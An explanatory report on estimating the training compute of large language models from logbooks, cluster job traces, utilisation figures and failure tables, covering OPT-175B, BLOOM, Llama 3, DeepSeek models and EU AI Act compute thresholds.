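# What training logbooks and cluster traces reveal about compute budgets and recipes

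## What training records contain and the terms needed to read them

Training a large AI model occupies hundreds or thousands of processors for weeks or months. During that time, engineers keep notes on what broke and how they fixed it. The scheduler, the program that assigns machines on a shared cluster, records every job, and monitoring software samples how busy each processor is. A few developers have published such records, mostly to help other engineers. Outsiders can use them to estimate how much computing went into a model and infer how its developer trained it.

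Suppose an agreement limits how much computing a developer may use on one model, and an inspector checks a data centre's records for compliance. The inspector wants to know the amount of computing, while the developer wants to keep its recipe private. A recipe is the set of choices that define how a developer trains a model: size, data, batch size, learning-rate schedule, stages and fixes. Managed access is an inspection arrangement in which the host may shield secrets while still showing what the inspector must verify. It is hard to arrange here because the same entries in the records often reveal both the amount of computing and parts of the recipe.

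Information about a training recipe can be hard to separate from information about hardware. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has a table of the batch sizes (the amount of text the model processes between updates) for a 32-billion-parameter model. The batch began at 8,192 sequences of text, dropped to 7,680 at step 18,500, and went back to 8,192 at step 21,010. Batch size is part of the recipe, but the team lowered it because it was down from four blocks of Google's TPU chips to three and needed a number divisible by three. Someone who saw only the batch sizes could guess that the hardware had changed.

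### How a training run proceeds

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts. The training program first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words). In each training step, it takes a batch of tokens, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the program computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The program then works out which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, and a component called the optimiser moves them all slightly. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and the learning-rate schedule is the plan for its value over a run.

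*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a run of 18 trillion tokens at 46.1 million tokens per step, or about 390,000 steps. The learning rate rose for the first 1% of the run and then fell linearly to 5% of its peak. During a run, the loss should fall quickly at first and then very slowly. A sudden jump in the loss is called a loss spike. Often the loss comes back down quickly and the run continues as before, but engineers worry most about the spikes where it doesn't.

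A model of this size does not fit on one GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic, so engineers divide the work among many GPUs. The way they divide it is called the parallel layout. Data parallelism gives different GPUs different parts of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits the individual tables of weights, pipeline parallelism splits the model's stack of layers into stages, and context parallelism splits long texts. In every layout, the GPUs have to combine their results before any of them can start the next step.

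*Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes a single job that runs in lockstep across thousands of nodes (servers with several GPUs each), so the job fails when any node fails. The mean time to failure is the average running time between a job's unplanned interruptions. For a job like this, it is roughly one node's mean time to failure divided by the number of nodes. If each node fails about once a year, a job on 16,000 nodes will fail about 44 times a day.

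A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and optimiser state from which training can resume after an interruption. Foreman lists its contents as the weights, the optimiser's numbers, the position in the learning-rate schedule and in the data, the step count and the state of the random-number generator. The inventory in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) shows that most of a checkpoint's size comes from the weights and the two running averages that the widely used Adam optimiser keeps for each weight.

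An interruption is any stop of a training job, planned or unplanned, and a restart resumes the job from a checkpoint. If the problem began before the latest checkpoint was saved, engineers do a rollback, which is a restart from an earlier checkpoint. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM360 K2* that they went back to earlier checkpoints to get past two significant loss spikes while training a 65-billion-parameter model. The steps after those checkpoints had used compute but did not contribute to the final model. Effective training time is the share of elapsed time spent on progress the team kept, so waiting, reloading and repeating work all reduce it.

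### Compute budget

A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. People count training compute in FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. OPT-175B, a model that Meta trained in late 2021, took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP according to the reference page *OPT-175B*. Cluster records contain GPU-hours and rarely include FLOP. One GPU-hour is one GPU allocated for one hour. To convert GPU-hours to FLOP, an outsider needs the utilisation, or MFU (model FLOPs utilisation), which is the useful arithmetic a GPU performs as a share of its rated peak.

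"Compute budget" has two meanings, and the gap between them is large. It can mean the final run, the one that produced the released model. It can also mean all the development work, including the small trial runs and the failed attempts. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) has unusually complete accounts for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Main pretraining run (384 GPUs for 30 days) | 276,480 |
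| Ablations for pretraining | 69,120 |
| Ablations for mid-training | 46,080 |
| Reset and debugging | 46,080 |
| Total | 437,760 |

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on general text, and mid-training is a shorter phase after it. Ablations are small experiments that each test one change. The total is about 1.6 times the main run, counting only pretraining work, but the ratio can be much higher. Experimentation can sometimes take ten times the resources of training the final model, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022).

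Even the first meaning is imprecise. Marin gives 6.437 trillion tokens as the total for its 32-billion-parameter model. That total leaves out some short diagnostic restarts and a final phase of 1.074 trillion tokens, which the team ran in full, found faulty and redid from an earlier checkpoint. The faulty phase was full-scale training of the same model on the same machines, and it used about a sixth as many tokens as the official total. Whether it counts as part of "the final run" depends on the definition, so an agreement that capped "training compute" without specifying this would be open to dispute.

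### The kinds of record

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) illustrates how records differ. It studies Acme, a data centre of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, using data from four sources. The study covers two clusters, with a total of 4,704 GPUs, from March to August 2023.

A job trace is a table from the scheduler's database. It lists every job that went through the scheduler, including small experiments, with its submission, start and end times, the processors and memory it requested, and whether it completed, failed or was cancelled. Acme's trace also includes each job's working directory, which may be more useful than it looks because people tend to name folders after their contents. Job traces don't include model size, training data or loss.

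The second source was telemetry, the automatic measurement of hardware in use. Acme's systems sampled processor activity, memory, network traffic and power every 15 seconds. Monitoring tools also report "GPU utilisation", the share of time a GPU was doing anything, which can be high even when MFU is low. The medians in Acme's clusters were 97% and 99%, though according to the study the measure can be a weak one. Foreman reports an MFU of about 17 to 22% for a 20-billion-parameter model on a different machine. Using GPU utilisation in a formula that calls for MFU could therefore overstate the compute several times over.

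The third source was the runtime log, the text that a training program prints as it runs, including error messages. Depending on the program, the log can include the loss at each step, so it can reveal much more about the recipe. The last source was profiling, a fine-grained measurement of a few representative jobs.

A runtime log can record interruptions that a scheduler's table may omit. Foreman describes a job on the Aurora supercomputer that logged step 37, with a loss of 11.80, at 21:06:41 on 23 May 2026 and then printed nothing for half an hour. A watchdog program killed it, swapped out a server and restarted it. By 21:57:49, when its time ran out, the job had reached step 296 and a loss of 5.68. The runtime log records all of this, but the scheduler allocated the machines only once, so its table would presumably have a single row for a job that ran until its time limit, with no trace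 of the lost half hour.

Engineers write two further kinds of record themselves. A logbook is a set of dated notes on what failed, what the engineers changed and why. The OPT logbook, written by the engineers on call, is 114 pages long, according to the page *OPT-175B*. Logbooks give reasons, which automatic records don't, but they include only the events that someone thought worth writing down. A failure table is a summary, compiled afterwards, that counts interruptions by cause. The best-known one, in Meta's Llama 3 paper, covers 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Failure tables are short and easy to check against other runs, but they omit the order of events.

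### What is public

Few training logbooks are public. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list whose maintainers ask readers for missing logbooks, had six entries for 2021 to 2023. Besides OPT-175B, they include BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research workshop, and GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, released their logbook along with the model. Meta AI said it wanted other researchers to be able to build on the work, and that the notes show how much compute the model took. BigScience went further and let anyone follow BLOOM's training curves during the run.

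Newer releases contain more. Liu and colleagues published K2's training and system logs, incident notes, the exact data order and 140 intermediate checkpoints. Marin now does everything in public. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, points readers to a live dashboard and a public tracker with the architecture, the data and a prediction of the final loss. The run began in August 2026 and ended on 5 November. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest open and live training run in history.

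The table below lists the main items. The figures for the four cluster traces come from *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, and those for GLM-130B and Llama 3 come from Foreman.

| Record | Period | What is public | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philly (Microsoft) | 2017, 3 months | Job trace | 113,000 jobs, 2,490 GPUs |
| Helios (SenseTime) | 2020, 6 months | Job trace | 3.36 million jobs, 6,416 GPUs |
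| PAI (Alibaba) | 2020, 2 months | Job trace | 1.26 million jobs, 6,742 GPUs |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | Nov 2021 to Jan 2022 | Logbook | 992 GPUs |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | From March 2022 | Chronicles, training curves | 384 GPUs |
| GLM-130B (Tsinghua) | 2022, about 2 months | Logbook | 768 GPUs |
| Acme (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | March to Aug 2023 | Cluster traces | 1.09 million jobs, 4,704 GPUs |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 54 days, published 2024 | Failure table | About 16,000 GPUs |
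| K2 65B (LLM360) | Published 2025 | Logs, incident notes, checkpoints | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Marin 32B | 2025 | Retrospective with run data | 6.4 trillion tokens |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 2025 | Playbook, configurations | 384 GPUs, 11 trillion tokens |
| Marin 535B-A23B | Aug to Nov 2026 | Live logs and full recipe | 18 trillion tokens |

Some other models come close to belonging on this list. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes its largest reasoning model as the strongest fully open one to date, and Interconnects AI noted in 2026 that a Swiss team had trained its fully open Apertus model on a further 2 trillion tokens. However, "fully open" covers weights, data and code, and logs may come later or not at all. When Hugging Face published its *SmolLM3* announcement, the configurations were already online, but the training logs had been promised and not yet released.

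### Who publishes and who does not

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, sorts developers by what they release. EleutherAI, Ai2 (the institute behind Olmo), Hugging Face and Marin release weights, training data and code. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, among others, release weights. Claude and the GPT models are available only as a service. Training records come almost entirely from the first group. Meta is a partial exception, having published a full logbook for OPT and a failure table for the much larger Llama 3. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) criticizes even developers who release their weights for not fully disclosing their data and recipes. Liu and colleagues attribute the secrecy to business considerations, given what such models cost.

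The evidence is therefore skewed towards open projects, which tend to have fewer resources and to be somewhat behind. *Olmo 3* was trained on roughly a sixth as many tokens as the Qwen 3 models whose performance it approaches. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts Marin's 67-billion-parameter Snowball model nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Much of the evidence is also old. The most-read logbooks date from 2021 and 2022, and the newest of the four cluster traces is from 2023, before the current generation of chips and before developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning. Marin's 2026 run provides some newer evidence about single runs, but the table has nothing comparable for whole clusters.

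Each account is also selective. Hugging Face says ordinary technical reports "only show what worked" and leave out the loss spikes and the debugging at two in the morning. Logbooks include more of this, which is much of their value. But all of these records come from people who chose to share them and had no inspector to satisfy. Any error rate an outsider works out from them therefore applies to honest records, and is probably a lower bound for others.

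## Estimating training compute from GPU counts and running time

There are two standard ways to estimate the compute used to train a model. The first uses the number of GPUs, their peak speed and how long they ran. The second uses the model's size and the amount of text it processed in training. Cluster records mostly contain the inputs for the first method, and published recipes contain the inputs for the second. Both sets of inputs are public for OPT-175B, BLOOM and Llama 3, so outsiders can estimate the training compute of these models and check the result.

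### The two formulas

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should estimate compute under the EU's AI Act, give the hardware formula as

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated as C = N × L × H × U, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of GPUs, L is the running time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one GPU in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, or the fraction of peak speed achieved. If the number of GPUs changed during the run, the formula is applied to each period and the results are added. A scheduler's table contains N and L. If the chip is known, H is in the manufacturer's data sheet. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, H is 312 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's A100 and 989 trillion for the newer H100. U is the hardest to determine, because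 schedulers don't record it and the "GPU utilisation" reported by monitoring software is not a valid substitute.

The model formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by some number and adds the result to a running total, which is 2 FLOP per weight. The program then goes backwards through the model to work out how the loss depends on each weight. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), a paper on Nvidia's training software, counts twice as many operations for this backward pass, because it has to find the effect of each layer's inputs as well as its weights. That makes 2 + 4 = 6.

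D counts every token the model processed, including repeats. OPT's dataset had about 180 billion tokens, but Zhang and colleagues planned to train the model on 300 billion, so using the dataset's size would have understated D. If D isn't reported, an outsider can multiply tokens per step by the number of steps, as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) does in its compute accounts.

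The model formula leaves out most of the arithmetic in attention, the operation that compares each token with others in the same sequence. In the Megatron-LM count, attention adds a fraction s/6h, where s is the sequence length and h is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). For OPT, with sequences of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, that is 2.8%. For the last stage of Llama 3 405B, with sequences of 131,072 tokens and a width of 16,384, it is 133%, so attention took more arithmetic than everything else together. Some people halve these percentages because each token only needs to be compared with earlier ones. The long-sequence stage covered about 800 billion tokens, against 15.6 trillion in the main stage, so its attention adds at most about 7% to Llama 3's total. The addition would be much larger for a model trained mostly on long texts.

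The European Commission accepts the simple formula if the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the sequence length. This test seems to be a mistake, because even for a sequence of a million tokens the threshold is only about 83,000 parameters, so every modern language model passes. The term s/6h suggests that the test should use the model's width instead of its parameter count.

### OPT-175B

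Zhang and colleagues trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s and reached up to 147 TFLOP/s on each, or 1.46 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in total. Dividing the reported total of 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP by that speed gives 2.95 million seconds, or 34 days. Several months before the run began, the Megatron-LM paper had also forecast 34 days for a model of that size on 1,024 A100s.

The run started on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022, which is 63 calendar days. Susan Zhang, the OPT paper's first author, has put the training time at 56 days. The equivalent of 34 days at full speed is therefore 54 to 61% of the time taken, and hardware failures and restarts took much of the rest. Multiplying the GPU count and speed by either duration would give 7.1 × 10²³ to 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 64 to 85% too high. The 34 days is a minimum because 147 TFLOP/s was the best speed, not the average. Some of the remaining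 time may have been slow running rather than stoppage, and the start and end dates don't show how much.

The token count is easier to check. Zhang and colleagues give a batch size of 2 million tokens, presumably 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. At that size, 143,000 steps come to 300 billion tokens. Taking "2 million" literally would give 286 billion, about 5% too low.

The model formula, however, gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, about a quarter less than the reported 4.3 × 10²³. The likely explanation is activation recomputation, a technique that saves memory. The forward pass produces many intermediate results (activations) that the backward pass needs later. Instead of storing them all, the program can discard most of them and repeat the forward pass when it needs them. This adds 2 FLOP per weight per token, which raises the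 formula's multiplier from 6 to 8.

The Megatron-LM paper has a full formula that includes recomputation. The arithmetic per token is

96 × l × h² × (1 + s/6h + V/16lh)

where l is the number of layers and V the size of the vocabulary. OPT has 96 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Putting in its dimensions gives 1.434 × 10¹² FLOP per token, and multiplying by 300 billion tokens gives 4.30 × 10²³. This matches the reported figure to three digits, so Meta almost certainly counted recomputation. It accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the gap, and attention accounts for most of what is left.

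The same run therefore has two defensible totals. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) calls them hardware FLOPs, which include the repeated work, and model FLOPs, which don't. Mixing the two can make an outsider's estimate wrong. If the 147 TFLOP/s includes repeated work, as seems likely, then combining that speed with the 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs from the model formula gives 25 days of computing, which is nine days too few.

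Counting repeated work also overstates utilisation. The speed of 147 TFLOP/s is 47% of the A100's peak, but if a quarter of the work was repeated, the model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) was only about 35%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) makes this correction for two Megatron-LM models, which ran at 135 and 138 TFLOP/s. Their utilisation falls from about 43 to 44% of peak to an MFU of 34 to 35%.

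Newer runs may need a smaller correction. Repeating only the attention step, as proposed in the 2022 paper on recomputation, would add about 3% to the computation for a model of OPT's shape, instead of a third. Meta trained Llama 3 on sequences of 8,192 tokens without recomputation. It isn't possible to tell from GPU-hours alone which method a developer used.

### Llama 3 405B and BLOOM

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the main configuration ran at 400 TFLOP/s on each of 16,384 H100s. At that speed, training would take 67 days without interruptions. The paper's failure table covers 54 days, which is at most 80% of the run, or about 72% if the run lost a tenth of its time. Treating the 54 days as the whole run would therefore give a compute estimate at least a fifth too low. The 67 days is probably also an underestimate,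 because Meta used only 8,192 GPUs for one stage and the paper doesn't say for how long.

The model formula gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly Meta's reported figure, but Meta may well have used the same formula, so the match is weak confirmation. GPU-hours are a better test. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites 30.84 million H100-hours for the model. At 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, that gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 17% above Meta's figure. Meta says that effective training time was above 90%, and subtracting a tenth for lost time lowers the estimate to 4.0 × 10²⁵, which is still 5% too high. The GPU-hours may also include some work after pretraining. Smaller effects, such as the 1 to 2% of throughput that Meta's GPUs lost in the midday heat, matter little by comparison.

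BLOOM provides a third check. BigScience planned the model around a fixed budget of a million A100-hours and used 1,082,990. Spread over 384 GPUs, that is 117.5 days, about the whole length of the run from March to early July 2022, so the GPU-hours seem to include the stoppages. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and processed 366 billion tokens, so the model formula gives 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The GPUs could have done 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those hours at their rated peak, so utilisation over the whole run, including stoppages, was about 32%.

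An outsider with only the GPU-hours would have had to guess BLOOM's utilisation. Using OPT's 35% would give a total 10% too high. That is close, but partly by luck, because the 35% is OPT's utilisation while it was running at its best, and BLOOM's hours include downtime. Using OPT's whole-run figure of 19 to 21% would give a total a third or more too low.

### Sparse models and low-precision arithmetic

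OPT, BLOOM and Llama 3 are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which split some of their layers into separate blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. P in the model formula has to be the 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too much.

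The report also gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, so we can also estimate the run's compute from the hardware. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured 385 TFLOP/s per GPU. Multiplying that by the GPU-hours gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper also gives about 250 billion FLOP per token, which yields the same total when multiplied by the number of tokens. Both results are about 13% above the simple formula, which leaves out attention among other things.

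The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhao and colleagues' speed and FLOP per token match so closely that they probably come from the same count of operations. The GPU-hours may also have been calculated rather than measured. The technical report gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the reported 2,664,000. If DeepSeek multiplied a typical rate by the number of tokens, its figure would leave out stoppages, whereas BLOOM's includes them. DeepSeek says it never had to roll the run back, so there may have been little to leave out, but an inspector would still want to know whether a reported figure includes stoppages.

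Even the measured speed depends on which attention comparisons are counted. For the same work on the same machines, Zhao and colleagues give 385 TFLOP/s (39% MFU) if they count only the half that the model needs, and 432 TFLOP/s (44% MFU) if they count all of them.

Low-precision arithmetic adds a larger source of error. GPUs can calculate faster with shorter, less exact numbers, and DeepSeek did much of V3's training in an 8-bit format called FP8. The H800's rated 8-bit peak is about twice its 16-bit peak, and Zhao and colleagues calculate their 39% utilisation against the 16-bit peak. An outsider who knew the run used FP8 might apply a typical utilisation of 40% to the 8-bit peak and estimate 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about double the correct figure. Applying the same 40% to the 16-bit peak would give nearly the correct figure, even though much of the arithmetic was 8-bit.

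Training compute may become harder for outsiders to estimate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that stores its expert weights in a 4-bit format. On existing chips, its mixed 4-bit and 8-bit operations have the same peak speed as 8-bit ones, but according to the paper, future hardware could make them a third more efficient. An outsider would then need to know how much of the work ran in each format on each chip.

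### How far a guess at utilisation can be off

The table compares the four runs. The last column divides the compute estimated from the model formula by the compute the GPUs could have delivered at their 16-bit peak over the reported GPU-hours. Slow running lowers this ratio, as do any stoppages included in those hours. The GPU-hours for OPT are based on 992 GPUs over 56 to 63 days.

| Run | GPU-hours | Model formula (FLOP) | Share of peak |
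|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 1.33 to 1.50 million (A100) | 3.15 × 10²³ | 19 to 21% |
| BLOOM | 1.08 million (A100) | 3.87 × 10²³ | 32% |
| Llama 3 405B | 30.84 million (H100) | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.66 million (H800) | 3.29 × 10²⁴ | 35% |

An estimate based only on the GPU-hours and the chip, assuming 26% utilization every time, would be between 25% too low and 39% too high for these four runs. That is accurate enough to tell a run of 10²³ FLOP from one of 10²⁵, but not to decide whether a run went 10% over a limit. These runs also make the method look more accurate than it would be in general, because all four developers finished a large model and published an account of it, and the 26% figure was chosen with the actual utilization already known.

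Software alone can make a much bigger difference. The Megatron-LM paper ran a model of about 175 billion parameters on A100s with two ways of dividing up the work. On 384 GPUs the speeds were close, at 144 and 153 TFLOP/s per GPU. On 1,536 GPUs, one method ran at 141 and the other at 44, or 14% of peak. At those speeds, training on 300 billion tokens would have taken 23 days with the faster method and 74 with the slower. A job trace would show the same number and type of GPUs for both, but more than three times as many GPU-hours for the slower one. Foreman's 17 to 22% on the Aurora supercomputer is also well below what Meta and DeepSeek achieved.

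A developer could use this uncertainty to hide compute by claiming that its software was slow. An inspector would find this hard to refute from a scheduler's table alone. It would be easier with a runtime log that records tokens per second, because the inspector could calculate the achieved speed from that rate and the size of the model, but this would reveal part of the recipe.

### Parameters and tokens

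Even a correct compute total is not enough to determine a model's size or how much text it was trained on. The model formula depends only on the product of parameters and tokens, so a large model trained on little text can use the same compute as a small model trained on a lot of text.

An outsider can estimate parameters and tokens from compute by assuming that the developer chose the most efficient combination, but the estimates can be far off. A common rule of thumb, dating from 2022, is 20 tokens per parameter, so D = 20P, C = 120P² and P is the square root of C/120. For Llama 3's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this gives about 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. The real model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. For OPT's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, the rule gives about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The real figures are 175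 billion and 300 billion, or fewer than two tokens per parameter. The parameter estimate is 39% too high for Llama 3 and less than a third of the real figure for OPT.

The rule fails for OPT because Meta built the model to match GPT-3 and the rule didn't exist yet. With Llama 3, Meta did aim for the most efficient size. It trained many small models on its own data, fitted a curve for the best number of tokens at each level of compute, and extended the curve to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The curve predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what Meta built. The outsider's assumption about Meta's motive was therefore roughly right, but the estimate was still well off because the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the data.

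Even Meta's published curve doesn't help much, because its results are far from the paper's own figures. The paper gives the optimal number of tokens as 0.29 × C^0.53, where C is training compute in FLOPs. For 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, this yields about 10.5 trillion tokens and 600 billion parameters. Rounding may explain part of the difference, because adding 0.005 to the exponent at this scale raises the number of tokens by a third.

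The guess is even less accurate for mixtures of experts. From DeepSeek-V3's training compute, the rule of 20 gives a dense model of about 165 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 actually has 37 billion active parameters and 671 billion in total, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The number of experts is also hard to infer from compute, because two mixtures with the same active size can use nearly the same compute and have very different numbers of experts.

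For a dense model, an outsider who knows the total training compute can often work out the parameter count P from the number of training tokens D. The step count and batch size together give D. For OPT, 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP and 300 billion tokens imply 175 billion parameters. Any error in the compute total causes a proportional error in P, so using 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which includes recomputation, gives 239 billion. A developer that wants to keep its model's size private can reveal total compute with fairly little risk, as long as it withholds step counts and batch sizes.

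### Official estimates and legal thresholds

The EU attaches legal duties to training compute. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts by default as having "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The European Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a model is "general-purpose", provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP or of knowing that it will. The notification should give the compute to two significant figures and explain the method. The Commission expects developers to estimate compute before a large run starts, since they have to reserve the machines in advance.

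Developers may use either formula, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. Developers need not count the recomputation of activations, and leaving it out would put OPT at about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 4.3 × 10²³. The total for the higher threshold includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic data, but developers may leave out research experiments that only taught their staff something.

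Utilisation remains a weak point in the hardware formula. The Commission assumes 50% in its two worked examples, which is higher than any of the MFU figures above. In one example, it estimates that an image model trained for 200,000 A100-hours used about 10²³ FLOP, right at the lower threshold. With BLOOM's 32%, the total would be 6.9 × 10²², below the threshold. The guidelines call the factor "GPU utilisation", so a developer might enter the figure from its monitoring tools, and a value like Acme's 97% would roughly double the Commission's result.

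*Training compute thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses both methods. It notes that complex architectures make compute harder to estimate and that standard methods are needed. DeepSeek's latest model is a good example. The larger version of *DeepSeek-V4* has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The model formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the threshold for systemic risk.

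For DeepSeek-V3, the fuller count of operations was 13% above the simple formula, and a similar increase would put V4 over the threshold. V4 handles attention differently, so the percentage may not apply. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The Commission lets developers leave out the compute used for the imitated models, so much of this work might not count. With the permitted 30% margin, a reported 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be acceptable for a true value anywhere from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.26 × 10²⁵.

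## What restarts and hardware failures show

Large jobs stop more often than small ones, so an outsider might try to infer how many GPUs a run used from its number of restarts. Meta's failure table for Llama 3 405B is the obvious starting point, because Meta published both the number of GPUs and a count of every interruption over 54 days.

### The Llama 3 failure table

Meta counted 466 interruptions in those 54 days, 47 planned and 419 unexpected. It attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The most common causes were faulty GPUs (148), GPU memory (72), software bugs (54), network switches and cables (35) and unplanned maintenance on single servers (32). Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. Effective training time stayed above 90%.

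Over the 54 days (1,296 hours), an unexpected interruption came every 3.1 hours on average. If all 16,384 GPUs were running throughout, the total was 21.2 million GPU-hours, with one unexpected interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours. With eight GPUs to a server, that is 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) cites Meta for a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. That figure comes from dividing 1,296 hours by all 466 interruptions in the same table, including planned stops and software bugs. Counting only the 78% attributed to hardware gives a failure every four hours.

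The table also has an error in its largest row. It lists faulty GPUs as causing 148 interruptions, or 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35%. The count is probably right, because the counts add up to exactly 419, while the percentages add up to only about 95%. Meta's statement that GPU problems caused 58.7% of unexpected interruptions seems to have the same error, since the counts give 64%. Meta also says cluster maintenance interrupted training at least once a day, which would mean at least 54 planned stops rather than the 47 reported. Some maintenance may have been counted as unexpected. These errors don't change the overall rate much, but this is the best-known failure table, and an inspector would probably have a less polished one to work from.

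### Restart counts and cluster size

OPT-175B is a good test of estimating GPU counts from failures, because Meta trained both it and Llama 3, and its GPU count is public. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts caused by hardware over two months and estimate more than 70 automatic ones, for a total of about 105. At Llama 3's rate of one failure per 51,000 GPU-hours, 105 failures in 63 days would imply about 3,500 GPUs, but OPT-175B was trained on 992.

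The OPT team inferred part of its count. It had replaced over 100 servers but restarted by hand only 35 times, so it took the difference as the number of automatic restarts. An outsider who used only the 35 manual restarts would have estimated about 1,200 GPUs, which is close to the true number even though it omits the automatic restarts.

In a more recent run, the apparent failure rate depends heavily on what is counted. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of Solar Open, a Korean model with 102 billion parameters, on 60 servers with 480 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Lablup, which makes the software that managed the cluster, gives three counts. Hardware monitoring recorded 17 failures in 55 days on the whole cluster of 504 GPUs. The training software recorded 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours of running. The session log has 224 multi-server sessions in 73 days.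 At Llama 3's rate of interruptions per GPU, it would take about 650, 900 and 6,500 GPUs, respectively, to produce these counts in the same periods.

The last figure is so far off because most of the sessions never started training. Lablup's analysis of recoveries covers only 22 sessions that did. In one case, the software retried a job 30 times in a row after 25 hours of successful training, and every retry failed. A scheduler's table would have a row for each attempt, so someone counting rows would count one persistent fault as 30 failures.

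ByteDance's data further weaken the case for the method. Wan and colleagues report on two production runs, each on 9,600 GPUs. The first, a dense model with over 70 billion parameters, had 155 failures in about three months, or 1.7 a day, not counting restarts for planned changes. OPT's 105 restarts in 63 days come to the same rate, even though the ByteDance run used almost ten times as many GPUs.

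### Why failure rates differ

The standard failure model is simple. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, fitted it to 11 months of data from two Meta clusters, covering 4 million jobs and over 150 million A100-hours. It is

mean time to failure = 1 / (N × r)

where N is the number of servers in the job and r is the number of failures per server per day. The formula assumes that servers fail independently. An outsider who knew r could turn it round and calculate N.

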